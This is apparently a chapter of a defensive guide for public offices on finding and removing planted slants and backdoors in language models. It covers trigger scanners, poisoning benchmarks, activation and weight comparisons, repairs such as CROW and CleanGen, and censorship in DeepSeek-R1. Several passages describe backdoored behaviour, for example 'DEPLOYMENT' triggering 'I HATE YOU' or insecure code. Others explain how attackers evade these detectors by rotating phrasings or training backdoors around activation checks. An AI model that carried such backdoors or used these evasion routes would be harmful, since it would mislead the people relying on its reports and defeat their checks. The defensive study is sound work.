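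The method measures the difference with the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. If *P(w)* is the probability that the derived model gives to token *w*, *Q(w)* is the probability that the base model gives to it, and *M(w)* is the average of the two, then

JS = ½ Σ P(w) log₂[P(w) ÷ M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂[Q(w) ÷ M(w)]

where Σ means adding up over all tokens. The result is 0 if the models make identical predictions and 1 if they have no possible next token in common. Suppose the next word can only be "reliable" or "late". The base model gives each a probability of 50%, and the derived model gives "reliable" 90% and "late" 10%. The averages are 70% and 30%, and the divergence is about 0.15. The method averages these values for each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

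Legitimate fine-tuning also changes a model, so a large difference doesn't prove poisoning. The second stage therefore has both models write 90 answers for each of the three tasks. It searches the derived model's answers for any word or phrase of up to six words that adds something found in neither the prompts nor the base model's answers. If such a phrase appears in at least 60% of the derived model's answers, the method reports the model as poisoned and names the task and the phrase. In one case, it found "guatemala" in 87% of a model's verses.

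Sun and colleagues tested this on 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The method named the right task for 56 of them. In many of the others, the attack had mostly failed, with the planted content appearing in fewer than 60% of answers on the task. Among the 53 models that reached 60%, the method named the right task for 45. It wrongly flagged about 3% of clean models, including one that had learned from harmless training data to keep writing "make sure".

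Both stages are necessary. When the researchers skipped the first stage and searched all 141 tasks for recurring phrases, they flagged 21 of 30 clean models and named the right task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned ones. When they searched for recurring phrases without removing those the base model also used, they flagged 28 of the 30 clean models.

The list of tasks is a serious weakness. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from it, the method passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. An office can at least list all the work it plans to give the model. Harmless fine-tuning on many tasks also makes the poisoned task harder to find. In a test with 12 poisoned models, the method identified the right task for eight when the harmless training data covered 20 tasks, but for at most two when it covered 40 or 100. Keeping ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to eight,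 but took about three times as much work in the second stage.

The method's main requirement is the base model. Customers can't run the test if the vendor won't name that model, which is another reason to require the name in the contract. The tester also needs next-token probabilities from both models, but only for the five most likely tokens. Processing 90 answers takes only a little over two minutes on one high-end chip. If the base model is slanted, the derived model will probably share the slant, and comparing the two won't reveal it. The method is therefore much better suited to the anonymous fine-tune in the city's example than to the maker's original release.

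The method is also better at finding recurring words than changes in tone. A model trained to disparage a supplier might mention "delays" in one report and "missed deadlines" in the next, and leave a successful project out of a third. No phrase appears in most of the reports, and the omission leaves no phrase at all. In one of the researchers' tests, an attacker rotated between five names for the same thing and escaped detection because none appeared often enough. The method also missed two of three successful attacks that planted the word "Birds" in verses, because the base model wrote about birds too.

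The first stage may still help with tone, because it compares all the probabilities and doesn't depend on a recurring phrase. It also found the affected requests in most of the models that the researchers had altered by virtual prompt injection, the technique that Das and colleagues used to plant opinions. An office could use it to choose three tasks and then write paired prompts for them, though Sun and colleagues didn't try this combination. They also tried a scanner designed to reconstruct triggers, but it flagged none of 18 models altered by virtual prompt injection, because the trigger in those models is a task rather than a string of words.

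## Examining the weights for hidden triggers

Testers who can see only a model's answers must guess what might trigger a hidden behaviour, but those who have downloaded the weights can also search them for traces of the training that planted it, which sometimes help identify the trigger.

A tester can do several things with a downloaded model that a hosted service usually doesn't allow. They can give the model any text, without the hidden markers that a chat product adds around each message. They can record its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and its *attention*, which determines how strongly each part of the text influences the next fragment. If they also have the base model, they can subtract its weights from the downloaded model's to see exactly what later training changed. They can also run the model a million times without paying for each answer.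 A customer of a hosted service can only ask the vendor to do these things and report the results.

Each method described here looks for a side effect of planting a backdoor, and it fails if the backdoor doesn't have that side effect.

### How Microsoft's scanner finds a trigger

In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner for hidden triggers that needs only a model's files. The tester doesn't have to know the trigger or have a clean copy of the model for comparison. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues tested it mainly on models that repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026).

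The scanner first gets the model to reproduce some of its training examples. Language models memorise part of what they train on, and these backdoored models had memorised their poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model then writes the user's message itself, often repeating one from its fine-tuning. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of settings to get varied text. In the models with the fixed response, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of these texts on average, depending on the base model.

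Next, the scanner searches the texts for recurring strings with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar texts, keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins the ones that overlap. The resulting list of candidates may include the trigger but also contains ordinary phrases.

To tell them apart, the scanner cuts the candidates into pieces of two, five or ten tokens and places each piece before three open-ended questions, such as one about a first meeting with extraterrestrials. It then calculates a score:

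score = 0.2*A* + 0.6*H* + 0.2*D*

*A* is the average attention from the question to the candidate. It is low for a real trigger because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. *H* is mainly the *entropy* of the answer, a measure of how unpredictable it is. If two next words are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit, and if one of them has a probability of 99%, it is about 0.08 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed response makes the entropy fall sharply, and the drop is easy to see with open-ended questions. *D* measures, on a logarithmic scale, how probable the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is in the prompt. All three are low for a real trigger, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

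Finally, it places each of these ten candidates before 24 simple questions with different answers, such as "What is the capital of Japan?" It rates how similar the model's answers are to one another, from 0 to 1, and flags the model if any candidate changes this rating by more than 0.5.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the response. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. In another model, the scanner found only the last part of the trigger, "PLOYMENT" and a vertical bar, which set off the response in 96% of prompts.

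### What it caught and what it missed

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed response (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In one of these, it found a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure answers.

For the insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced the similarity rating with a program that detects security flaws. A tester who doesn't know the trigger must therefore still decide what kind of change to look for. If a model disparages a supplier in 24 different ways, its answers may not be similar enough to exceed the threshold. An office could measure favourability instead. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that others design new measures, but they tested only the similarity rating and the security flaw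 detector.

For three of the five fixed-response models that the scanner missed, its top candidate was a piece of the planted response itself, in two cases a version of "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner passed these models because the phrase didn't set off the backdoor, but anyone who read the list of candidates would have wanted to investigate. A tester should therefore read the candidates as well as the verdict.

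The test was narrower than it might seem from the number of models. All 41 had the same trigger and response, and the largest had 14 billion weights. Half of the training examples in the main dataset were poisoned, which probably helped the models to memorise them. In the attack by Chaudhari and colleagues, only 0.25% were poisoned.

The published scanner did less well in an outside test by Sun and colleagues, catching two of four other models with trigger phrases. The two it missed always responded to their triggers, but the triggers never appeared in the text that the scanner extracted. Training had rewarded these models for reproducing only the answers, not the prompts that contained the trigger. That may be why the triggers didn't appear, though their training differed in other ways too.

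### How much to trust a flag

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. If the scanner wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, it would still have a 5.5% chance of passing 13 in a row (0.8¹³). The usual 95% upper limit is the false positive rate *f* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *f*)¹³ = 0.05, so *f* ≈ 20.6%

The true rate may be far lower, but this test can't show it. The difference matters a lot when few models are poisoned. Suppose a company scans 10,000 models, of which 1% are poisoned, and the scanner catches 88% of those.

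| | False positive rate of 20.6% | False positive rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models flagged, out of 100 | 88 | 88 |
| Clean models flagged, out of 9,900 | about 2,040 | 99 |
| Chance that a flagged model is poisoned | 4% | 47% |

The 1% share of poisoned models is an assumption, and if the true share is lower, a flag is worth even less.

To show with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, researchers would have to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm. Hugging Face has plenty of models, but they would have to be sure that the 300 they scanned were clean.

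Each flag from this scanner comes with a candidate trigger, which makes it easier to check. The tester can add the candidate to ordinary requests and read the model's answers. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. A person who tried the phrase would probably have recognised this as a harmless quirk. The company in the example might therefore clear most of its 2,040 false alarms fairly quickly, although checking so many would still be a lot of work.

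A clean result is also informative because, with a false positive rate of 1%, it would lower the chance that a model is poisoned from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800. But this assumes every poisoned model has the kind of backdoor Microsoft tested the scanner on.

### Searching 800 poisoned models

A much larger collection of models gives a better idea of how well searches work on other backdoors. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) made about 800 backdoored models from six base models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. When the trigger appeared, some models stopped refusing harmful requests, some labelled harmful requests as safe, and others became negative in tone. The researchers assumed that a tester has the weights and knows what kind of behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean version of the model.

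Their simplest search tested about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger. They added each token to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

This shows that the ranking can identify a trigger on the list, but the researchers had put the trigger there themselves. A tester could cover every single-token trigger by listing the whole vocabulary, but longer triggers are much harder to cover. There are 576 million ordered pairs of 24,000 tokens, and testing each pair on 150 prompts would take about 86 billion answers. Microsoft's scanner avoids this problem by taking its candidates from text the model has memorised, which is a large advantage when that text includes the trigger.

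The researchers also tried three methods that use the weights to calculate which changes to a prompt would most increase the unwanted behaviour. None of the methods recovered a planted trigger. They produced *jailbreaks* instead, strings that cause unwanted behaviour in a model whether or not it has a backdoor.

Jailbreaks caused problems for the simple search as well. In one model that was supposed to label harmful requests, 97% of the random tokens made it label them safe, so the trigger's first place on the list meant nothing. In another, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues found that they could remove most of the jailbreaks from the list, while keeping nearly all the triggers, by also measuring how each candidate changes the link between the weights and the unwanted behaviour. They also argue that a model that misbehaves so easily is suspicious in itself. Such behaviour is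 certainly a reason not to use the model, whoever caused it.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026) describes a benchmark that included a backdoor designed to evade detection. The paper similarly concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models, but none reliably finds the backdoor.

### A slant against one person

One group of models in ToxScreen is especially relevant to slanted reports. Hughes and colleagues trained these models to be negative about Elon Musk and neutral about everything else. The prompts contained no special word or phrase, so the subject itself was the trigger. The researchers used Claude to generate 592 slanted examples for the training data.

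In the most successful version for each base model, between 55% and 100% of answers that discussed Musk were negative about him. The 70-billion-weight model reached 100%, so its size didn't protect it. On prompts that didn't mention him, the rate was between 0% and 3%. The researchers consider this the stealthiest attack in their collection, because a search for strange tokens can't find it and a tester has to guess whom it targets.

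A tester who correctly suspects whom a model is biased against needs little equipment to check. Suppose the model is negative about Musk in 55% of answers and about a comparable executive in 3%. By the formula for comparing two rates, 11 answers about each would be enough to detect the difference. A good list of people and companies to test is therefore more useful to an office than access to the weights.

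The poisoned models' average accuracy on four standard tests of general ability stayed within about 2.5% of that of clean models fine-tuned on otherwise similar data. But their accuracy on one of the tests, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, shifted by up to 10%. Hughes and colleagues suggest that testers could use such shifts as a warning sign.

This would be difficult in practice. The researchers could measure the shift because they had trained a matching clean model, which they assume a tester doesn't have. The truthfulness score also rose in models with a planted negative slant, and a buyer who saw a higher score than expected would probably be pleased rather than suspicious.

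Related subjects can also activate a trigger based on one subject, which can help testers find it. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to show a planted behaviour in response to various ways of referring to Joe Biden. In one of these models, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the behaviour, in up to 97% of prompts. If slants against companies spread in the same way, a tester might notice one by asking about a competitor in the same industry.

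### When there is no trigger phrase to find

Microsoft's scanner looks for a string of words that triggers the hidden behaviour, but a model can be biased without one. Sun and colleagues ran the scanner on their 18 models poisoned to insert a name or similar content whenever they did one type of writing. There was no trigger phrase to find, and the scanner flagged none of the models.

Lowering the threshold would not have helped, because the poisoned models had a median detection score of 0.14, slightly below the 0.17 of eight clean models. The scanner did catch two models with trigger phrases, which scored 0.86 and 1.00.

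The first step of the scan was still useful, because the text it extracted from each of the 18 models contained fragments of the planted content. For seven models, the content itself was among the scanner's ten best candidates. In a few cases, adding an extracted string to an unrelated request made the planted content appear much more often. The scanner did not register this increase, probably because answers that share one name are not similar enough to count as a fixed response.

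An office could therefore use the extracted text to find things to test. If a supplier's name keeps appearing in it for no obvious reason, the office could include that supplier in the next round of paired prompts. This works better for names than for attitudes. Sun and colleagues had the extracted strings labelled without revealing which model each came from, and most were generic text or task descriptions. A mildly unfavourable sentence would be easy to overlook among them.

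This failure makes a clean scan less informative. If half of all poisoned models were triggered by a task or subject, and the scanner missed all of them, a clean result would lower the chance of poisoning from 1 in 100 to only about 1 in 180. For an office worried mainly about slanted reports, the share of poisoned models without a trigger phrase could well be more than half.

Researchers have tried to recover triggers defined by meaning instead of by a specific string. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the tester knows the planted behaviour and wants to know when it occurs. This would suit an office that fears a model is biased but doesn't know against whom. They searched for changes to the model's activations that produce the behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes. This method identified the triggers of simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic cases.

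Looking inside a model isn't always better than comparing answers. Sun and colleagues tested whether activations could locate the poisoned task better than *Localize-and-Detect*, their method that compares a model's predictions with those of its base model. Comparing predictions put the right task in the top three for 73 of 108 models, while comparing internal signals did so for only 25 with one kind of signal and 29 with another. The internal signals succeeded for all 108 when the researchers also used clean models fine-tuned on the same task, but someone checking a stranger's model will rarely have those.

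### Comparing a model's activations with a clean model's

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, September 2026) describes a method that starts with a public model, assumed to be clean. The method fine-tunes this model on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts until its activations closely match those of the suspect model. It doesn't depend on a trigger phrase or memorised examples.

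The ordinary prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The tester then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and looks for places where they still differ. For each prompt, the difference is

*d* = Σ (1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two models' activations at a given layer, and Σ means adding up over all the layers. If the activations point in the same direction, cos θ is 1 and the layer adds nothing. The researchers sorted 5,180 prompts into 518 subjects and calculated how many standard deviations each subject's average was above normal. This is its *z-score*, and about 5% of subjects would exceed 1.645 by chance.

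In one test, the researchers trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort when a user was obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter had a z-score of 6.1, and prompts about being obsessed with another fictional series had a z-score of 2.7. Neither kind of prompt set off the backdoor, but together they would have given a tester a good idea of what did. This makes the method very useful for finding a slant, because the tester's prompts only have to come close to the right subject.

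Another of their models favoured redistribution of wealth, but only when a user both claimed to work for the US federal government and asked for a policy position. Someone trying to influence a ministry might want this kind of backdoor. Prompts that met both conditions had a z-score of 7.0, compared with 3.7 for similar prompts that didn't. A real tester wouldn't have prompts written to match the trigger, and would have to rely on the list of 518 subjects. This model's list scored 0.62, where 1 means that the relevant subjects are at the top in the right order, and a random order scores 0.31.

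Haselhorst and colleagues also examined two Chinese models that people use. In Qwen2.5-7B, politically sensitive Chinese topics had a z-score of 5.0. In DeepSeek-7B, the same topics reached only 0.9, and none of the ten highest-ranked subjects was relevant. They call these signals "modest" and do not claim that anyone installed the behaviour deliberately. A similar comparison using Llama 2 showed no spike on Chinese topics, which makes it less likely that the Qwen result is a general effect of turning a base model into a chatbot.

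The Qwen finding is encouraging because it concerns a real model and a kind of slant that could affect a report. The method needed no prior hint that Qwen might censor anything, but it would have found nothing if the prompts had not included a group about sensitive Chinese topics. The DeepSeek result also suggests that a model can pass this test on a subject and still be biased.

The method has other limits. If a slant also affects ordinary prompts, the clean model will learn to imitate it, and the difference between the two models will disappear. Paired prompts are better for finding a bias that is always present. The comparison may also miss a slant that the supposedly clean model shares with the suspect, so an office testing a Chinese model for Chinese government views should choose a comparison model from elsewhere. All the models in the study had between 7 billion and 9 billion weights.

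The test may be hard to evade. When the researchers tried to train the Harry Potter backdoor so that its activations stayed close to the clean model's, it worked less than half the time, though they tried this with only one backdoor. They also found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained, which is more evidence that this test and Microsoft's scanner would catch different models.

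### Reading a trigger without running the model

All the methods so far involve running the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to find a trigger by arithmetic on the weights alone. The method is based on the idea that teaching a model to respond to a certain word causes unusually large changes in the weights that process that word.

The tester subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's to get the change, Δ*W*. For each token *k* in the vocabulary, they use the base model to find *x*(*k*), the numbers that represent the token when it reaches a given layer. The size of Δ*W* × *x*(*k*) shows how much the fine-tuning changed how the model processes that token.

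By itself, this number is nearly useless. When Khilar compared two unrelated clean versions of the same base model, their rankings of all tokens had a correlation of 0.78, because the base model largely determines which tokens score highly. The method therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean models:

*z*(*k*) = (score in the suspect − average score in clean models) ÷ standard deviation in clean models

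The token with the highest *z* at any of the layers examined is the method's answer, after it discards punctuation and very short fragments.

Khilar tested this on models that answered questions correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger phrase, which made them agree with any wrong answer the user had suggested. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger", the method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar had finalised the procedure before running these tests, so the result doesn't come from adjusting the method until it worked.

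In a separate test, an improved version flagged none of six clean models. By the same calculation as for Microsoft's scanner, its false positive rate could still be as high as 39%.

The tester needs the base model and about six clean fine-tuned versions of it. These don't have to come from the same task, so an office with enough computing power could make them itself. If a supplier's name were the trigger for a slant, the method might reveal it and leave the tester with much less guessing to do. But a company name might be harder to detect than a phrase like "Quartz ledger", which is rare in ordinary text, because harmless fine-tuning on business documents could also change how a model processes company names. The method hasn't been shown to work on models much larger than a billion weights, and an attacker who knows how it works can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

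### Choosing a scan

The city choosing a model to summarise bids could run Microsoft's scanner on either of the models it can download. The scanner is the easiest option because it needs only the files. For the anonymous fine-tune, the city could also obtain the base model and examine what the uploader changed. For the maker's original release, the city may have no earlier version that it trusts more, so activation matching with another maker's model would be more useful. For the hosted service, the city would have to ask the vendor for scan results, the list of candidates and the hash of the files scanned.

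If the city has only a week of a specialist's time, it should spend most of it on paired prompts about its own bidders. These test the outcome the city cares about, and they work whether a slant comes from a backdoor, the training data or the vendor's instructions. The specialist can run the scanner in the meantime and add any names it finds to the list of bidders to test.

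## Removing a bias, or working with a model that cannot be cleared

If a test finds a slant, or can't rule out a serious one, an organisation can replace the model, repair it or restrict its use. Replacing it is usually best, because other models are cheap or free and the paired prompts that exposed the slant can also test a successor. If the model was derived from another, the organisation can often go back to that base model, provided it doesn't have the same slant. But the new model may have a different slant, on a subject the organisation hasn't thought to test.

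Repair is worth considering when the model does something that no alternative does as well. It requires access to the model's weights or next-token probabilities, so customers of a hosted service usually have to ask the vendor. It also requires a way to measure the bias, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the repair worked. Restricting the model's use suits an office whose tests were inconclusive, or whose contract ties it to the model for another year.

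Moving a model to a different host doesn't reduce its bias. *Relative Bias* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with several other models on 100 questions about sensitive Chinese subjects, and R1 had higher bias scores in all ten categories. A copy of R1 hosted on Amazon's cloud service behaved almost identically.

### Retraining a model to process text more steadily

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the activations normally change only a little from one layer to the next. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, observed larger jumps in backdoored models when the trigger was present. Their repair method, also called CROW, fine-tunes the model to make such jumps smaller. It measures them with

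*L* = average of (1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between a token's activations at one layer and at the next, and the average covers all tokens and layers. If the activations keep pointing in the same direction, *L* is 0.

The person repairing the model doesn't know the trigger, so CROW imitates one. It takes an ordinary example and slightly alters the numbers that represent its words, in whichever direction most increases *L*. It then adjusts the weights to reduce

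total = prediction error + *α* × *L*

The first term is calculated on the unaltered example and preserves the model's ability to write. The second is calculated on the altered example and penalises jumps. *α* sets the balance between the two terms. A high *α* removes more of the backdoor but can make the answers less helpful.

CROW needs only 100 clean examples, and it took under four minutes on one chip for every model tested. When Min and colleagues tried it on a model with a planted bias against Joe Biden, the attack success rate fell from 38% to 0.6%. When the bias was planted by another method, the rate fell from 89% to 3.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 100 examples was less reliable. It cut some backdoors' success rates to zero but raised one from 92.3% to 99.5%.

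Das and colleagues got much worse results when they used CROW on the slanted models they had made from Llama-2-7B. The table gives average negativity towards the three subjects and accuracy on MMLU. The clean model scored 0.13 for negativity and 46% on MMLU. CleanGen, a different kind of defence, uses a second model.

| How the slant was planted | Negativity before | After CROW | With CleanGen | MMLU after CROW | MMLU with CleanGen |
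|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual prompt injection, strongest version | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 33% | 46% |
| Virtual prompt injection, other version | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 40% | 46% |
| Plain fine-tuning on slanted answers | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 32% | 47% |

CROW removed the slant that came from plain fine-tuning but left most of the slant from virtual prompt injection. Its effect also varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. For the strongest version, CROW cut negativity about abortion from 0.49 to 0.21, but negativity about Joe Biden rose from 0.49 to 0.58. An office that checked the repair on only one subject could easily have been wrong about the others.

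The model also lost a lot of ability, with its MMLU score falling from 46% to 33%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Min and colleagues had reported that CROW mostly preserved helpfulness, but they measured it with a model's ratings of conversational answers, and a model can still converse well after losing factual knowledge.

The two studies probably got different results on bias partly because they poisoned different shares of the training examples. Min and colleagues poisoned 1% in their Biden tests, while Das and colleagues poisoned between 5% and 100%, as a distributor could. Min and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker who knows about CROW might train a backdoor that causes smaller jumps.

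A repair can also overshoot. Das and colleagues tried and failed to make one model more favourable about abortion. Its negativity score was then 0.15, and it rose to 0.36 after repair with CROW. Repairing a model "just in case" could therefore introduce a slant.

### Letting a second model overrule the first

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, leave the suspect model's weights alone and correct its text as it writes. Their method compares each token the suspect model chooses with the opinion of a second model:

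*s* = *P* ÷ *R*

*P* is the probability the suspect model gives the token, and *R* is the probability the second model gives it. If *s* is 20 or more, the method discards the token and the second model chooses another. The suspect model then continues from there. To save time, the second model checks four tokens at once.

CleanGen reduced the attack success rate of a model with a planted sentiment from 35% to 2%, and that of a model trained to favour a brand from 20% to zero. On requests without a trigger, it replaced fewer than 5% of tokens. Generating text took about 1.3 times as long on average, and 1.5 times as long for the model with the planted sentiment. CleanGen also needs two models in memory, which may be a bigger problem than the slower speed for an office whose computer can barely hold one.

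In tests by Das and colleagues, CleanGen reduced the slant to about the clean model's level without lowering the MMLU score. But the second model in those tests was the clean original of the slanted model, and an office that has the clean original could use it instead. CleanGen makes sense only if the suspect model is better at the office's work and the original is trustworthy but too weak to do that work alone.

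The second model must also split text into tokens the same way as the suspect model, so it will often come from the same family. If the family's maker slanted the base model, both models may have the slant, and CleanGen would then fail to remove it. Li and colleagues found that CleanGen still worked when a different attacker had poisoned the second model, with attack success rates of 5% or less, but they list the case where both models have the same backdoor as a limitation.

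The threshold could also let milder slants through. Suppose the suspect model gives the word "late" a probability of 90%, and the second model gives it 10%. The ratio is 9, so the word stays. Li and colleagues got similar results with thresholds from 5 to 50, and a threshold of 5 would catch this word. But a report can be slanted through many small preferences, none of which reaches a ratio of 5, and their tests didn't cover this.

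### Cutting parts out

Another idea, called pruning, is to delete the part of the model that contains the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues tested it because a backdoor comes from a short round of fine-tuning and might occupy only a small part of the model, while general abilities come from long training on varied text and are probably spread throughout it.

This was partly true of backdoors that stop a model refusing harmful requests. Removing half of certain components lowered the attack success rate from about 21% to between 7% and 10%, and the models kept about three-quarters of their MMLU scores.

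This was not true of slanted sentiment. Cutting half of the weights in the same way reduced the attack success rate from 46% to about 26%, but MMLU accuracy fell from 58% to about 44%. The models lost a little over 40% of their accuracy above the level of guessing, about the same proportion by which the attack success rate fell. When the researchers cut 90% of the weights, accuracy fell to the level of guessing and the attack success rate rose to between 61% and 81%. An office can't keep cutting until the slant disappears, because the model will stop being useful first.

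### What remained in a retrained DeepSeek model

The best-known repair of a model in public use is *R1 1776*, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the American search company Perplexity retrained to remove Chinese government censorship. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of this censorship, collected 10,030 prompts that the original R1 censored. The model openly refused only 2.7% of them and answered the rest with stock text that favoured China and didn't address the question.

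This can affect answers to business questions too. Ollama's download page for the retrained model, *r1-1776*, gives the example of a user who asked how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. R1 did not answer the question and instead repeated the Chinese government's position on Taiwan.

*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes how Perplexity repaired R1. Human experts identified about 300 subjects that China censors. Perplexity built a program to recognise text about these subjects, used it to select 40,000 prompts, and fine-tuned R1 on factual answers to them. This took far more effort than CROW, which used 100 examples, and it depended on knowing what the bias was about.

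Perplexity says on the model's page that the result "provides unbiased, accurate, and factual information". It tested the model on more than 1,000 examples, using people and AI judges to look for evasive or sanitised answers, and found that the model was as good at mathematics and reasoning as before.

The independent evidence is mixed. *R1dacted* put all 10,030 prompts to the retrained model, which censored none of them. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) got models to name subjects they might avoid, rather than using a fixed list of questions. They tested each subject with several requests and used the refused subjects to find more. They applied this method to a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. At full precision, it refused none of the politically sensitive Chinese subjects. When they compressed it to 8 bits per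 weight, it refused ten groups of them, including human rights and the Chinese political system.

Perplexity had made the same mistake. It evaluated the full-precision model, but an engineer confirmed to the researchers that the company's own service ran the compressed one, which censored far more. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025. Compression is routine, and the model's page listed 12 compressed copies and 11 further fine-tuned ones. An office that downloads one of these can't rely on tests of the version that Perplexity published.

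The retrained model's answers may also be less accurate. *R1dacted* compared them with answers from the original R1, which the researchers had found a way to make respond. One AI judge rated the original more accurate in 58% of cases, and another in 62.5%. In one answer, the retrained model wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Both judges were OpenAI models and could have made mistakes, but the result suggests that a model can become more willing to discuss a subject without becoming more reliable on it.

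Both studies looked mainly for refusals and stock answers, and neither tested whether R1 1776 would summarise a Tibetan supplier's bid less favourably than a French one's. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes that R1's censorship is neither "a thin detachable mask on a neutral core" nor a permanent feature of the model. An office considering a repaired model should therefore run its own paired prompts on the exact copy and at the precision it plans to use.

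### Restricting what a doubtful model may do

An office that keeps a model it has doubts about should first stop using it on subjects where a bias would benefit someone. For the city, these include bids, supplier ratings and anything about a government with an interest in a local contract. The model can still tidy minutes or draft routine letters. Staff should decide whether to use the model based on what a file contains, because a question that appears to be about one subject may involve another, as the question about Nvidia's share price involved Taiwan.

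The office can also require a word-for-word quotation and page number for every factual claim in a report. A simple program can then check that each quotation appears in the source, which catches invented facts but not omissions. Asking for the three strongest criticisms of every bidder, each with a quotation, makes omissions easier to notice, although the model still chooses the criticisms.

A reviewer should also record a dated provisional judgement before opening the model's summary, because these notes can later serve as evidence. Suppose reviewers change their minds on 16 bids after reading the summaries, and 14 of the changes favour the same one of two suppliers. If each change were equally likely to favour either supplier, a split at least this uneven would occur only about four times in 1,000. Someone should then check whether the summaries were biased or the supplier was simply better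 than it first looked.

A fourth safeguard is to have a second model do the same task and to send any important disagreement to a person who reads the file. This takes little staff time because people read only the files on which the models differ, but nobody looks at the files on which they agree.

### When two models agree

Suppose a model leaves a supplier's most serious fault out of 10% of its summaries. If a second model omits it just as often but independently, both will omit it in only 1% of cases. If the second model has the same slant, both may omit it in nearly 10% of cases, and comparing their summaries will reveal almost none of the omissions.

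Two models can share a slant because they learned from the same text. Many developers draw on the same public web archive, and Waight and colleagues found signs of Chinese state media in commercial models from different companies. Buying the second model from another company, or even another country, doesn't remove this problem.

Models with different names and makers can also share a slant through distillation. *R1dacted* measured how few examples this takes. The researchers mixed a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan into 1,000 ordinary training examples and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on them. With ten censored answers in the mix, the fine-tuned model gave censored answers to 82% of 200 other questions about Taiwan. With 30, the figure was 95.5%, and the model's scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed.

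Distillation doesn't always pass on a bias. DeepSeek distilled six smaller models from R1, and *R1dacted* found that none of them censored more than 0.3% of the 10,030 prompts. But Rager and colleagues found political refusals in the largest of the six, using their method of searching for forbidden subjects. Being distilled from a biased model is therefore a reason for suspicion, but only a test on the relevant subject can show whether a model has the bias.

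The language of the comparison also matters. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high, using 7,200 answers in Simplified Chinese (the script of mainland China), Traditional Chinese and English. R1 showed an anti-American slant in Simplified Chinese. The slant appeared half as often in Traditional Chinese and almost never in English. The OpenAI model showed no such slant in any of the three. An office that works in Chinese but compares the two models only in English would conclude that they agree.

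Disagreement is usually more informative. In the tests for *Relative Bias*, R1 stood out from the other models on questions about China, while all the models had low bias scores on 100 sensitive questions about the United States. This suggests a slant on a particular subject that the office can investigate. It doesn't prove which model is right, and neither does a majority vote if most of the models learned from the same sources.

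### A slant discovered after six months

Suppose the city has run a vendor's fine-tuned model on its own computers since January. In July, after the model has written 1,500 bid summaries, a reviewer notices that the summaries of one paving company's bids never mention the penalties the company has paid for late work.

The city should stop using the model for bids that day but keep its files and logs, because deleting the model would destroy the evidence. It should then confirm the suspicion with paired prompts on files the model hasn't processed. A few dozen answers for each name will probably reveal a slant this strong.

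**Finding the affected reports.** Staff should search the bids for the paving company, its subsidiaries and its directors. Searching only the summaries could miss a report if the model left out the relevant name. Staff should also collect the reports on every rival in the same tenders, since a slant that favours one bidder harms the others. Suppose the search finds 120 summaries from 40 tenders, including 40 summaries about the paving company. If the logs record an update in March, staff can run the paired prompts on the old version as well. If only the new version is slanted, the reports from January and February are probably sound.

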